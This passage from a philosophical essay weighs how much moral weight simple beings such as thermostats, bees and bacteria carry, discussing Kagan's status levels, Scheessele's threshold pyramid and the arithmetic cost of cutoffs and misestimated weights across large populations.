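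His argument favours the small-interest version, on which a thermostat has less to lose. But that version needs a common scale for the size of interests, which we have been unable to find. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that combining the two versions counts a person's capacities twice, once for giving her more to lose and again for raising her status.

As Lloyd points out, basing weight on capacities also has the unacceptable consequence that people with severe cognitive impairments would count for less than others. Kagan tries to avoid this by including capacities that a being could have had or stands to gain. Lloyd replies that it is hard to see why facts so remote from a being's actual capacities should matter this much. If they do, a thermostat might count for slightly more even before its manufacturer installs planned learning software.

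### Cutoffs and levels

Someone who can't specify the whole weight function might still round the smallest weights down to zero. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, if Tomasik's function falls steeply enough and we cut it off below some very small amount, his practical conclusions could match those of Muehlhauser, who thinks the weight does reach zero. But choosing a cutoff still means drawing a line. If we put it at one trillionth, our digital thermostat counts when we measure by neurons but not when we measure by steps per second. Whichever measure we use, two nearly identical devices could fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

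Treating the cutoff as a convenience, on the view that the weights below it are real but not worth tracking, is reasonable for one being at a time but may not be for large populations. A participant in the discussion of Hausman's article observed that rounding a ten-billionth of a foot off someone's height wouldn't affect any decision, whereas rounding off tiny moral weights might. Soil invertebrates each have far fewer neurons than a human, but they have more in total than all humans. Similarly, if each of the world's 10³⁰ bacteria had a weight of 10⁻¹³, together they would count as much as 10¹⁷ people, and a cutoff at one trillionth would exclude them all. Many people would welcome that result, but it is a substantial moral decision that they would need to defend.

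Kagan proposes using perhaps four, five or six levels of status in practice, because we know too little about other beings, and are not motivated enough, to act on finer distinctions. We would then not need a separate number for every species, but we would still need a weight for each level and a boundary between each level and the next. Suppose there are six levels, with a person at 1, a thermostat at one billionth and equal ratios in between. Each level then has about 1/63 the weight of the one above, so two beings that differ only slightly could differ in weight by a factor of 63 if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If each level instead had a tenth of the weight of the one above, the bottom level would have a weight of one hundred-thousandth rather than one billionth.

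Kagan would give thermostats no moral weight because he considers them too simple to have desires, but Brouwer and van der Deijl are not convinced that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity.

Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, uses a pyramid with three thresholds: having a good of one's own, being sentient and being a moral agent. Each threshold a being passes gives it a higher status. The region below all three is for "negligible-minimal" status. Scheessele accepts that even some unintelligent machines may have a good of their own, so a thermostat could be one region above the bottom, alongside oak trees.

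He recognises that thresholds can leave unfair gaps. A being that has the required capacity but uses it badly qualifies, while one that makes good use of a similar capacity may not. Adding more thresholds narrows the gaps. A continuous scale has no gaps, but it could imply that harming an intelligent person is worse than harming a less intelligent one.

Scheessele adds another cutoff, proposing that among intelligent machines, we have meaningful obligations only to those with "functional morality", meaning that they behave as if they had moral obligations. A thermostat fails this test. An oak tree would fail it too, but Scheessele applies it only to machines. He also doesn't give the regions of his pyramid numerical weights. He would save a pet over a machine if a lifeboat had room for only one of them, but we can't use his pyramid to choose between one pet and a million machines.

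### How much a wrong weight costs

Defenders of tiny weights could concede that their numbers are uncertain and still prefer them to a line. A line in the wrong place may lead us to ignore a being completely, whereas a slightly wrong weight will make our decisions slightly wrong.

Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a bee's true weight is 0.01, and we often have a chance to save a bee from a total setback at some cost to ourselves. The costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. We should save the bee whenever the cost is below 0.01. If we underestimate its weight, we will wrongly refuse in some of those cases, and each time the loss is 0.01 minus the cost. Adding up these losses, and comparing them with the losses from ignoring bees altogether, gives

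relative loss = ((estimated weight − true weight) ÷ true weight)²

If our estimate is 0.009, we lose only 1 percent as much as we would by ignoring bees. If it is 0.005, we lose 25 percent as much. So a slightly wrong weight does little harm. But if it is 0.001, we lose 81 percent as much. Overestimates can be much worse. If our estimate is 0.1, we lose 81 times as much as we would by ignoring bees, because we keep making large sacrifices for small benefits.

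The defence therefore works if we know roughly how much a being weighs morally. Research might one day give us a rough weight for bees. For the thermostat, our five measures differed by a factor of 300 trillion, so we have little reason to expect a small error.

For a single thermostat, even an enormous relative error may not matter. If its true weight is one billionth and we use one trillionth, the passer-by still leaves the window open. But ignoring the thermostat entirely would also do little harm, at most a billionth of a unit per decision. Weighting has a much greater advantage over drawing a line for animals such as bees, which may have a good deal at stake. Someone who draws a line can get some of the same protection by giving the beings outside it an expected weight, in case the line is in the wrong place.

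Large numbers make small errors expensive:

error in the total = number of beings × error in each one's weight

Suppose a thermostat's true moral weight is one trillionth of a person's, but we think it is one billionth. We would count 20 billion thermostats as equal to 20 people, when the correct figure is 0.02. If we had to choose between saving 15 people's lives and sparing all the devices a total setback, we would choose the devices and let 15 people die for a benefit worth a fiftieth of one life.

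We also can't expect our errors to cancel out. Thermostats of the same model all have the same moral weight, so if we overestimate one, we overestimate them all. If we overestimated the weight of each bacterium by just 10⁻²⁰ of a human's, the total error would be about as large as the moral weight of all humanity.
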